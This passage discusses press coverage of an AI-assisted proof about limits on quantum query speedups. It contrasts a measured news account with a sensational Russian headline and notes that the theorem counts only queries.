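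Domingos also ignores that the theorem counts only queries. On the day of the announcement, Swayne (2026) pointed out in the news article *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the result sets no general limit on computing time and doesn't determine the commercial value of quantum machines. Swayne took it to mean in practice that designers of quantum algorithms should look for problems with mathematical or physical structure.

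On 17 November the Russian site SecurityLab still published the more dramatic version, in an article by Antipov (2026) whose headline begins *20 лет без ответа, 3 дня работы ИИ* ("20 years without an answer, 3 days of work for AI"). The rest of the headline says that a neural network destroyed the myth that quantum computers are all-powerful. Specialists had not believed that myth, and the banner of Aaronson's blog says that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all the solutions in parallel.
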